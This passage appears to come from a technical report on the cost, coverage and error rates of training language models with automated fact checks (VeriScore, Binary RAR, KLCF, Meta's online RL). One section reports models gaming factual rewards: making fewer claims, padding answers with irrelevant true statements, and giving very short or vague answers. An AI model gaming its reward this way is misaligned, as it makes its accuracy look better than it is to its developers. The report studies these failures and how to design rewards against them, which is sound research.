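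But the reported preparation time looks low. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the verifier judged about 693,000 claims. If each claim came with 3,000 tokens of evidence and instructions, then by the rule of thumb, verification alone would take four H100s about 20 hours at peak speed. That would leave no time to sample the answers or train the scoring models. Li and colleagues' settings also list eight chips, not four, for training those models. Even if preparation took ten times as long as reported, though, the saving would make up for it after about 194 steps, less than half of a full run.

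Search fees could widen the gap. A full run generates about 211,000 rollouts. At FActScore's average of 52 searches per answer, Serper's fees would come to about $8,200, more than the cost of the chips. A developer could avoid these fees, and some of the delay, by giving FActScore a local copy of Wikipedia too, which would reduce KLCF's advantage.

The time per step can also change during training. In the KLCF run that started from a model with no chatbot training, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700. A developer who times only the first few steps of a similar run will underestimate the cost.

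### Making each online check cheaper

Chen, Asai and colleagues kept a verifier in the training loop but greatly reduced its workload. Their method, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), uses the all-or-nothing score described earlier and saves money in two ways.

The researchers fetched documents once for each prompt, before training began. The prompts came from WildChat, where each one already had an answer. The researchers searched Google with that answer, saved up to ten web pages and discarded prompts with fewer than three. During training, the system searched only the saved pages, which it could reuse for every rollout and every later pass through the data.

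It also checks each answer in a single pass. The verifier, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads the whole answer along with eight passages of up to 512 tokens, whereas VeriScore calls the verifier once per claim. On 8 H100s, this processed two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time, depending on answer length.

Most runs lasted 2,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. That makes 256,000 checks per run, more than five times as many as in the Meta team's online design. If each check used 6,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, it would cost about 0.64 cents at the middle token prices, and all 256,000 would cost about $1,600. The same number of VeriScore checks would cost about $95,000 at those prices.

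The saved pages greatly reduce search fees. With one query per prompt, a run of this length would need at most 32,000 searches, which cost $24 from Serper. At VeriScore's 33 searches per answer, searches for the same run would cost about $6,300.

These prices don't apply to live checking. A user's question arrives without a reference answer to search with, and the system may never see that question again, so it can't spread the cost of one search over eight rollouts and several passes. A developer who uses the price of a training check as the price of a live check (c) will underestimate the cost of live checking.

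Some of the checks also have no effect on the model, because the training method compares the rollouts for a prompt with one another, and sometimes all eight get the same score. This is more likely with an all-or-nothing score than with a percentage. The researchers didn't use Binary RAR to build offline pairs because too many prompts gave answers with identical scores.

The table compares the checking work in each design. The prices exclude testing and failed runs.

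| Design | Answers checked | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune | 8,360 | $418 | Checks at $0.05 |
| Meta, supervised plus DPO | 70,000 | $3,500 | Checks at $0.05 |
| Meta, supervised plus online RL | 46,000 | $2,300 | Checks at $0.05 |
| KLCF, 14 billion parameters | About 106,000 before the run, 211,000 rollouts scored without search | $1,400 | Preparation and training chips |
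| Binary RAR | 256,000 | $1,600 | Verifier tokens at $1 and $4 per million |

### Failed runs and testing

A developer rarely gets the settings right the first time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report five online runs with different rewards. In three of them, a judge model preferred the original model's answers more often than the trained model's, even though training had raised factual precision. Each run generated new answers, so it needed 16,000 new checks. The five runs also shared 30,000 checks for supervised fine-tuning, which brought the total to 110,000.

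Copying a published training method avoids some of this experimentation, but settings don't always transfer. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a penalty to keep the trained model close to the original, and made it three times as strong for their 4-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion one. In one test with a weaker penalty, the model raised its score by giving very short, uninformative answers. When they used VeriScore as the reward instead of Binary RAR, they stopped training after 1,000 steps because continuing damaged other skills.

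Repeated KLCF runs are cheaper because they can share the same preparation. Li and colleagues, for example, tried six combinations of reward weights on the 14-billion-parameter model. However, they built separate checklists and truthfulness models for each of their three model sizes, so a developer who changes the original model should budget for new preparation.

Testing also requires checks. The Meta team's six test sets contain roughly 1,770 prompts, so testing one model costs about $88 at $0.05 per check. Testing the original model, the supervised model and all five online versions takes more than 12,000 checks, about three quarters as many as one online run uses. Human checking would cost about $7,000 per model at the $4 per answer the researchers cite, and they left it out because of the cost.

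Other skills need testing too. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped a run if its score fell by more than 10% on any of ten benchmarks covering skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. This rule requires tests during the run as well as at the end.

The following budget is for the Meta team's online design. It assumes each run occupies the 40 training and generation chips for a full day. The $0.05 price per check covers the separate checking hardware.

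| Cost | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, sampled answers and supervised fine-tuning | Under $20 | Under $20 |
| Fact checks | $2,300 | $5,500 |
| Chips for online training | $2,880 | $14,400 |
| Factual testing | $265 | $619 |
| Total | About $5,500 | About $20,500 |

The five-run total is close to the illustrative deployment's $20,000, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each run takes a day. If each run took six hours, five would cost about $9,700. Neither total includes staff time. Two weeks of an engineer's time at an assumed $100 an hour would add $8,000, more than the computing bill for a single run.

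### How training changes the cost of later answers

Training can also raise or lower the cost of generating every later answer. The Meta team's trained model writes a chain of reasoning before it answers, which the original Llama model did not do. In one published example, a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the reasoning is about 360 words long, or roughly 500 tokens.

At $4 per million tokens written, 500 extra tokens cost 0.2 cents per answer, or $200 a day at the illustrative deployment's assumed 100,000 queries a day. This reduces the saving from training. If training replaces a $0.05 check, the saving per query falls only to 4.8 cents. But if training replaces the retrieval system priced earlier at about $655 a day, the extra reasoning takes away almost a third of the saving. Users also wait longer for an answer. A developer whose model already writes out its reasoning may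 not face any extra cost.

On a set of biographies, Binary RAR instead cut the average answer from 30.0 claims to 13.6, with almost no loss of correct claims. Shorter answers cost less to generate, but the operator saves more on checking if it continues to check them. At the 1.1 cents per claim estimated earlier for VeriScore, the cost of fully checking one biography would fall from 33 cents to 15 cents. The Meta team's model also made fewer claims, but the average fell only from about 46 per answer to 40.

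KLCF, by contrast, pushes answers to be longer because its checklist rewards the model for including more facts. When Li and colleagues applied it to a Qwen model that already worked as a chatbot, their example answer became significantly longer. An operator who continued to check KLCF's answers would therefore pay to check more claims per answer. The price of a check (c) should be based on the trained model's answers if the operator plans to check them, and on the original model's answers when calculating the cost of the checks that training replaces.

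### Costs that belong to both options

Training on fact checks and checking every answer both require a verifier and a source of evidence. If an operator would build the same verifier and search index either way, counting their full cost as part of training makes training look more expensive than it is.

Suppose the verifier and index cost $5,000 to build. Training and checking every answer both require them, so the $5,000 doesn't affect the difference in cost between the two. Counting it only toward training would raise the upfront cost from $20,000 to $25,000 and add a day to the payback time in the simplest version of the illustrative deployment.

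If the operator trains the model and keeps checking some answers, it can split the cost between the two by number of checks. Five runs of the Meta design need about 110,000 training checks. Checking half of the illustrative deployment's queries for 30 days takes another 1.5 million. Training accounts for about 7% of the checks, so its share of the $5,000 is roughly $340.

Verdicts on rollouts, saved pages for training prompts and KLCF's checklists exist only because of training, so their full cost belongs to the training run rather than being shared. So does the verifier's if the alternative is to retrieve documents before answering, since that method doesn't use a verifier.

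Some of the equipment in the published systems could be used for both training and checking answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues put their checker on a server that the training machines contacted over a network, and a live service could use the same server. Li and colleagues used the same Wikipedia index and 72-billion-parameter verifier to prepare KLCF and to run some of its tests.

But using the same verifier for training and testing can hide errors. If it regularly accepts a certain kind of false claim, training may encourage the model to make such claims, and the test will miss them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for their training checks and final factual tests, partly to reduce this risk. A developer should therefore budget for some independent testing even when the training and live checks share a verifier.

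## How many errors remain after training

In published tests on small open models, training on fact checks cut the share of unsupported claims in long answers by 10% to 42%. The residual error rate, meaning the share of claims still unsupported after training, was 29% to 39%.

The table covers three methods from the previous section and a newer one, calibration-aware generation. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each step of their own reasoning as reliable or unreliable before answering.

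| Method | Starting model | Unsupported claims before | Unsupported claims after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's online RL | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 31.9% | 42% |
| Binary RAR | Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 37.5% | 39% |
| KLCF | Qwen2.5-14B, raw | 53.2% | 38.8% | 27% |
| KLCF | Qwen2.5-14B, chatbot version | 38.9% | 35.0% | 10% |
| Calibration-aware generation | Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 29.2% | 27% |

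Some unsupported claims may be true, because most of these tests also count a claim as unsupported when the search finds nothing about it.

### What each method changed

The 31.9% for Meta's model is an average over six test sets. After training, 79.7% of its claims were supported on AlpacaFact, a set of general requests from users, but only 47.1% were supported on biographies. A service that mostly answers questions about people could still make more unsupported claims than supported ones.

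Training also made the answers more informative. In tests by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0, while the number of unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. If all 100,000 daily queries assumed in the illustrative deployment produced answers like these, users would receive about 1.1 million unsupported claims a day with training, compared with 2.2 million without it.

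Binary RAR had a different effect on short questions, where the model learned to abstain. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested it on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In the table below, the figures before training are calculated from their error rates and the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
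| PopQA before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the training removed about 18 wrong answers for every right answer it lost. On GPQA, where the model was more accurate before training, the ratio was only about five to one. Abstention therefore offers a better trade-off on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

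KLCF improved factual accuracy less when the model had already been trained as a chatbot. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, here the share of claims in biographies that Wikipedia supports. In their headline result, KLCF raised the score of a raw model without chatbot training from 46.8% to 61.2%, but the ordinary chatbot version of the same model already scored 61.1%. Applying KLCF to the chatbot version raised its score to 65.0%. A developer with a finished chatbot should therefore expect a gain closer to 4 points than to 14.

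KLCF improved the completeness of answers more than their precision. Li and colleagues tested it on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, and measured recall by counting supported claims against a target of 64 per answer. The chatbot version's recall rose from 41.2% to 68.6%, and its precision rose from 78.8% to 80.8%.

In one published example, the researchers asked who the lawyer Amal Clooney is. The original chatbot gave the wrong birth date, Oxford college and American law school, and the KLCF version got all three right. KLCF is designed not to teach the model new facts, so the model had probably seen the right details before and failed to recall them. Much of the text that the KLCF version added was general praise that nobody could check.

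Calibration-aware generation works on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. To build the training examples, Luo and colleagues checked each reasoning step with VeriScore and labelled it reliable if enough of its claims were supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to keep only what the reliable steps supported, without adding anything new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the factual score from 67.8% to 79.8%.

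The trained model writes the labels itself and needs no search. In the lighthouse example, it might generate a height of 34 metres, label that step as unreliable and leave the height out of the answer.

For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. A further stage of training, in which the model learned from a larger model's predictions, raised recall to 76.8% and lowered precision to 69.7%. Final answers became about 63% shorter.

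### Different checkers give different error rates

Error rates from different papers aren't directly comparable, even when the papers use the same questions. Before factuality training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model averaged 42.0% precision on five test sets in tests by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, and 62.9% on the same five sets in tests by Luo and colleagues. On Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions, the two figures were 22.2% and 58.9%.

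The two starting models were not identical, because Luo and colleagues first taught theirs to write out its reasoning. They also used GPT-5 to extract and judge the claims, while the Meta team used smaller, specially trained models. If most of the 21-point gap comes from this difference in checkers, switching checkers can change the measured error rate almost as much as the training did.

Luo and colleagues also tried to reproduce the two online RL methods. On Llama, precision went from 62.9% to 63.0% with Meta's type of reward and to 62.6% with Binary RAR, whereas the original papers reported precision gains of more than 20 points. Recall rose from 67.7% to about 81% with both methods.

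The reproduction used different training questions and a different checker, and researchers often tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. Luo and colleagues' method may also have had an advantage in their tests, since GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and judged the results. Still, a published gain may not carry over to another model and set of questions.

A developer can correct a measured error rate for the checker's own mistakes:

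true error rate = (measured rate − share of true claims rejected) ÷ (1 − share of false claims accepted − share of true claims rejected)

Suppose the checker marks 32% of claims as wrong. The best tools in an earlier comparison accepted 36% of false claims. If this checker does the same and also rejects 10% of true claims, the true error rate is about 41%. If it rejects 20% of true claims, the true error rate is about 27%. Human labels on a sample of claims would show which correction to use.

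### How models game the reward

The simplest way for a model to game a factual reward is to make fewer claims, because an answer whose only claim is correct has perfect precision. If the reward also counts correct claims, the model can add true statements that have little to do with the question, as in the answer about Leon Wildes described earlier.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to prevent both with a reward in three parts:

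reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × P

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. P is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and preference count. Adding 1 to T discourages very short answers, because a single correct claim scores 0.5 on the first part, while 40 correct claims score 0.98.

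The researchers trained a model with each of five combinations. In the last column, 50% means that a separate judge model showed no overall preference between the trained model's answers and the original model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
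| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

A developer who looked only at factual scores would choose the combination of precision and detail, whose answers the judge liked least. Those answers contained many general statements that were true but irrelevant. The researchers chose precision and preference as their main version.

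Their DPO model had a similar problem. It gave slightly more supported claims than the original model, but the judge preferred its answers in only 37.8% of comparisons. Limiting the length difference between paired training answers did not preserve the quality of the model's answers.

Chen, Asai and colleagues blame partial credit. Suppose an answer has ten claims and one is false, so its precision is 90%. Adding ten obvious truths raises precision to 95% without fixing the error. Under Binary RAR, both answers score 0, and the model can raise its score only by removing the false claim.

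On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general requests, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 after training with VeriScore as the reward, but only to 53.9 with Binary RAR. The VeriScore-trained model tended to write vague, high-level text. However, the paper's description of the VeriScore reward doesn't mention a preference term like the one in Meta's reward, so the drop may not apply to Meta's final version.

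A model can exploit Binary RAR by giving very short answers, which the penalty described in the previous section helps to prevent. The researchers tried three other rewards: a pass mark on VeriScore, the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and a factual rating from 0 to 10. All three made the model less useful.

Li and colleagues found that using FActScore as the only reward made the raw Qwen model leave out facts. Its recall on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, fell from 66.1% to 53.2%. KLCF's checklist counters this by rewarding the model for including facts it is known to be able to produce.

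KLCF's reward needs both its truthfulness score and its checklist. When trained with only the truthfulness score, the model reached 69.6% on FActScore, but its recall on LongWiki fell to 36.9%, and a judge preferred its answers on Factory only 15.3% of the time. When it was trained with only the checklist, the judge preferred its answers 81.5% of the time, but its precision on LongWiki fell slightly below the original model's. The judge clearly didn't penalize false claims enough, so a developer needs to measure both preference and precision.

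Calibration-aware generation avoids this kind of gaming in its main training stage because the model imitates finished examples instead of searching for high-scoring answers. The model can still learn to say too little if the rewriting step removes too much.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Even when the error rate per claim is low, most long answers can contain an error. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 claims in an answer are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The table applies the same calculation to other error rates and lengths.

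| Claims that are wrong | One-claim answers fully right | Five-claim answers fully right | 40-claim answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 68% | 15% | Almost none |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 98% | 82% |

For 95% of 40-claim answers to contain no errors, only about 0.13% of claims could be wrong. The trained models above all have much higher error rates.

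Real errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get a whole biography wrong. With 2% of claims wrong, a 40-claim answer contains 0.8 errors on average. If each bad answer had exactly one error, 80% of the answers would be bad. If every claim in each bad answer were wrong, only 2% would be bad. The share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from 20% to 98%, so an operator has to measure it directly.

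Even the error rate per claim depends on the method of averaging. After Binary RAR training, the average biography had 13.6 claims, of which 8.6 were correct, so about 37% of all claims were wrong. The published error rate for biographies is 45.8%, probably because the researchers calculated a percentage for each biography and then averaged the percentages. That method gives a short, inaccurate biography as much weight as a long, accurate one.

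An operator should choose how to measure errors based on the harm they would cause. A reader who skims a long answer for background may care mostly about the share of claims that are wrong. But someone who copies the answer into a report needs all of it to be right, so the operator should then measure the share of answers that contain any error.

### Larger models and search

A large model isn't necessarily more accurate than a small one trained for factuality. In Meta's tests, DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, averaged 55.0% precision, compared with 68.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained for factuality. On Factory-Hard, DeepSeek V3 scored 22.3%, almost the same as Llama before that training.

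Training a model to reason didn't help by itself. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model related to V3, averaged 44.7%. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaged 38.3%, while a similar Qwen model without reasoning training averaged 51.4%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that reasoning training mostly rewards mathematics and coding and neglects factual accuracy.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have more factual knowledge. But two results described earlier show that their unaided knowledge still has gaps. Calderon and colleagues found recall failures in GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted unsupported claims when it checked answers without search. Neither result measures how often the newer models make false claims in ordinary answers.

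A more accurate starting model leaves fewer errors for training to fix. If a hypothetical 5% of a model's claims were wrong and training removed 40% of those errors, the error rate would fall to 3%. Training would prevent two errors per 100 claims, compared with 23 in Meta's experiment. KLCF's smaller gain on the finished chatbot is consistent with this.

Search can reduce errors more than training does. Luo and colleagues tested calibration-aware generation with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average score over biographies and FAVA, a set of questions that draw on several sources. The score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The Qwen3-8B results include the extra stage with a larger model.

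| Model | No training or retrieval | Training only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 62.4 | 78.8 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.1 | 65.7 | 84.7 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.4 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 84.8 |

Most of the benefit of retrieval came from biographies, where it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 84.4, while training alone raised it only to 49.6. On FAVA, retrieval raised the score from 71.2 to 73.2, and training alone raised it to 75.1. Whether training can replace retrieval therefore depends on what users ask. Training improved every model's score even when they also used retrieval, which suggests that it also helps a model decide what to take from the retrieved documents.

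### Is there a floor?

A theoretical argument suggests that a model that always answers from memory can't avoid some errors. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech made it in their 2024 paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. It assumes the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things are true.

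The argument relies on the Good–Turing estimate. If 200 of 1,000 observations are of things that appear only once, the next observation has about a 20% chance of being something new. Similarly, if many people's birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, many other people's birthdays probably don't appear at all. A calibrated model will still produce plausible birthdays for those people, and most will be wrong. Its error rate on such facts should therefore be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text.

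Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the argument in 2025 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They showed that a model that can't reliably tell valid statements from invalid ones will also generate invalid ones. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after its initial training.

Abstention can bring the share of wrong answers below the floor, because "I don't know" is not a false claim. The floor then applies to wrong answers and abstentions combined. Binary RAR's results on PopQA are consistent with this. The share of questions without a right answer rose from 79.6% to 82.0%, while the share with a wrong answer fell by 44 percentage points. The operator then needs another way to answer the questions the model abstains on, or has to leave those users without an answer.

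Kalai and colleagues also argue that common tests encourage guessing because they give no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI illustrated this in 2025 with results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its older o4-mini model was right on 24% and wrong on 75%, and almost never abstained. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by right answers alone would put the older model first.

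They propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for errors to match. If a right answer earns one point and the required confidence is t, a wrong answer should lose t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is three points at 75% and nine at 90%.

Luo and colleagues use the same rule to decide which reasoning steps to keep. If a true statement adds u₁ to an answer's value and a false one subtracts u₂, a model should include a statement when its probability of being true is at least u₂ ÷ (u₁ + u₂). Their best results came from thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5, on tests that reward completeness as well as accuracy. By this rule, a threshold of 0.4 suits a service where a false statement does only two thirds as much harm as a true one does good. A medical service would need a much higher threshold, which would make its answers shorter.

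A real service's error rate may differ from the floor for several reasons. The theorem describes a model after its initial training, and later training can change how often the model answers. Retrieval can supply facts that the model never saw. The theorem also doesn't account for how often users ask about rare facts. Some errors in large models come from the failed recall that Calderon and colleagues found, not from missing knowledge, so better recall could reduce them.

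Rewarding abstention does not guarantee that a model will abstain on the questions it would get wrong. After Binary RAR training, Qwen3-8B declined more than half of the PopQA questions, yet about 60% of the answers it gave were wrong.

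## Which users' questions the training reaches

A formula for coverage, the frequency-weighted share of queries whose answers the training improves, is:

coverage = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

For each distinct question, f is its share of all factual queries, and b is 1 if training improves the answer and 0 if it doesn't. One question that makes up 2% of queries counts as much as 2,000 questions that each make up 0.001%.

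### Measuring coverage

An operator can estimate coverage from a random sample of queries in its own logs. Common questions appear in the sample more often than rare ones, so it doesn't need reweighting. The operator removes queries that don't call for facts, such as requests to rewrite an email. It then runs the rest through the model before and after training and checks both sets of answers.

Suppose 600 factual queries remain. The results below are invented.

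| Subject of the query | Queries | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 420 | 40 | 10 |
| Rare | 180 | 80 | 10 |
| All | 600 | 120 | 20 |

Coverage is 120 out of 600, or 20%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. A benchmark with equal numbers of well-known and rare subjects would have given an estimate of 27%. At the assumed $0.05 per check, the 1,200 checks cost $60. The operator can also split the sample by topic to find out where more training would help.

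The operator has to decide in advance what counts as an improvement, especially when the model learns to abstain. For example, Binary RAR reduced wrong answers on PopQA by 44 percentage points. Coverage is at least 44% if replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" counts as an improvement, but close to zero if only a new right answer counts.

Some answers will improve by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Running the original model twice on the same questions and comparing the answers gives an estimate of this chance improvement, which can be subtracted from the improvement measured after training.

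Coverage also differs from the share of checks the operator can drop. An answer that goes from ten false claims to five has improved but still needs a check.

### What people ask chatbots

Factuality researchers often test models on biographies, because Wikipedia makes them easy to check, but users' requests are more varied. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Messages seeking information, including questions about people, current events, products and recipes, rose from 14% of the total in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29%, and writing about 24%.

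Answers in the other categories can also contain factual claims, so 24% is a low estimate of the share worth checking. But an operator that counts every message as a factual query will overestimate the savings from training. With this mix, a service would need more than 400,000 messages a day to get the 100,000 factual queries assumed in the illustrative deployment from information-seeking messages alone.

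### Coverage from stored facts

When training stores particular facts, coverage depends on how heavily users concentrate on the same questions. A common assumption is a Zipf law with exponent 1, under which users ask the second most common question half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The share of queries that fall on the k most common of N questions is:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

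Each sum is close to the natural logarithm of its last denominator, plus 0.577. For a million distinct questions, the bottom sum is 14.39. The top sum is 9.79 for the 10,000 most common questions and 12.09 for the 100,000 most common. Dividing by the bottom sum gives 68% and 84% of queries. Ten times as many labels therefore cover only 16 percentage points more of the queries, and the remaining 900,000 questions account for the last 16%.

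The result is sensitive to the exponent, which an operator should estimate from its own logs after grouping different wordings of the same question.

| Assumed exponent | Top 10,000 questions | Top 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36% of queries | 61% of queries |
| 1.0 | 68% | 84% |
| 1.2 | 91% | 97% |

The number of distinct questions matters less. With an exponent of 1, increasing it from one million to ten million lowers the shares to 59% and 72%.

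These percentages are upper limits, partly because the model already answers many common questions correctly. Suppose it is right on 80% of queries about the 10,000 most common questions and 50% of queries about the next 90,000. Storing every answer in the first group perfectly would improve the answers to about 14% of all queries, and doing the same for the second group would improve another 8%.

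Storing a fact also costs far more than checking one. Lin and colleagues generated about 1.16 million words of study text per question. At the assumed price of $4 per million tokens written, and with four tokens to every three words, that is about $6 per question, compared with $0.05 for a check. Covering 10,000 questions this way would cost about $62,000, and 100,000 would cost about $620,000. Using a model priced at $0.40 per million tokens would cut both totals to a tenth. Common facts may need less text, but even after this much study material, the model in that experiment got a third of the questions wrong.

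### Accuracy on rare facts

Models make more errors on rare facts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced the PopQA question set and measured the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views. Of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, an open model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, and a version of GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model, answered only 19% correctly.

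In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to the training text by counting how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with ten such documents and more than 55% of questions with 10,000.

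More recent models store more facts, but small ones such as Qwen3-8B still do poorly on PopQA. Large models have a different weakness, which is recall. Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 disproportionately involved rare facts.

Users most need help with rare questions, but storing facts in the model is least economical for these because each label applies to so few queries. A general habit of leaving out doubtful claims could help if it carries over to subjects outside the training set.

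### How far the habit carries

In an early experiment, Tian and colleagues tested FactTune on people and medical conditions that they had kept out of training. On 50 new conditions, the share of correct claims rose from 63.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 78.3%. But the training set contained biographies of other people and answers about other conditions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the improvement would carry over to a different kind of question.

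Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, tested larger differences between the subjects used for training and testing. They had small models write about people, the plots of books and films, or medical terms, and removed the claims that failed a check against Wikipedia. They trained each model on what was left, then tested it on all three kinds of subject. The table gives the percentage of claims that the evidence supported.

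| Model and test subject | No training | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6 | 58.8 | 67.5 | 47.9 |
| Mistral, medical terms | 34.6 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 31.6 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 46.6 |
| Llama 2, plots | 47.4 | 51.9 | 59.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama 2, medical terms | 33.2 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 57.9 |

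Training on a different subject improved accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. The median gain was about 62% of the gain from training on the tested subject. In the remaining case, Llama 2 became less accurate about plots after training on medical terms.

Much of this improvement came from writing less. After training on plots, Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to 13, and it declined half of the requests. As a control, Newman and colleagues also trained models on answers with claims removed at random. On biographies, this alone raised Mistral's score from 29.6% to 53.4%, more than half of the gain it got from training with fact checks. They didn't test this control by training on one subject and testing on another, so it's uncertain how much the fact checks contributed to the transfer.

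*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed how preference training uses the verdicts. Ordinary DPO rewards every sentence in the preferred answer, including false ones, and penalizes every sentence in the rejected answer, including true ones. Mask-DPO ignores the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true sentences in the rejected one. The researchers trained a small Llama 3.1 model on 8,046 questions. On 177 test questions about new topics, its share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%.

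That score came from the same checker that labelled the training data. When the researchers used FActScore instead, the share of correct claims rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%. On biographies, which were further from the training questions, FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average biography lost about 16 false claims but also nearly 5 of its 17 correct ones.

Gu and colleagues also compared two ways to divide the same number of training questions among topics. Asking one question about each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, while three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. With twice as many questions, covering more topics still gave a higher score, 73.0% compared with 71.6%. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore usually add topics before adding questions about the same ones.

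Training on topics closer to the test topics also helped, though the evidence is modest. The researchers measured the distance between topics with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text, and split the training topics into a nearer half and a further half. Llama scored 73.4% after training on the nearer half and 68.9% after training on the further half. But when they used another model's embeddings, the gap was under one point, about the same as between two random halves. Which topics count as near seems to depend on the model.

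Questions labelled "out of domain" can be very similar to the training questions or very different from them. *FAITH* (2026), a more recent training method, trains on trivia, science questions and Google queries, and its out-of-domain test is another set of short factual questions. A gain on that test would be weak evidence about long medical answers. An operator should look at the test questions before applying a published result to its own traffic.

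### Why unfamiliar facts can cause false claims

Becker and colleagues' warning about training a model on facts it doesn't know also applies to corrections from a fact check. Training a model to give the lighthouse's height as 24 metres instead of 34 may teach it to state precise figures it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this risk in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, then varied the proportion of unfamiliar facts in the training set. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its errors on questions it could previously answer increased roughly linearly. Stopping training early avoided most of this increase, because the model had not yet learned many of the unfamiliar facts.

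*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) reports a related problem with facts that models had seen but barely learned. The researchers trained models on true facts that were either well known or little known. Training on the little-known facts lowered accuracy on later questions by 5 to 10%. They argue that the model learns to pay less attention to the particular subject and give a typical answer for that kind of question. For example, it might give a plausible nineteenth-century year when asked when any lighthouse opened.

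Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that models responded to unfamiliar questions in the way that the training set had answered its own unfamiliar examples. The models guessed if those examples had specific answers, but learned to say "I don't know" if the researchers changed the answers to that. A developer can therefore keep unfamiliar questions in the training set, as long as the target answer is some form of "I don't know".

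Newman and colleagues extended the finding to long answers and qualified it. They compared training on accurate Wikipedia text with training on the model's own answers. The table gives the percentage of supported claims.

| Training text | Mistral, biographies | Mistral, plots | Llama 2, biographies | Llama 2, plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 13.6 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
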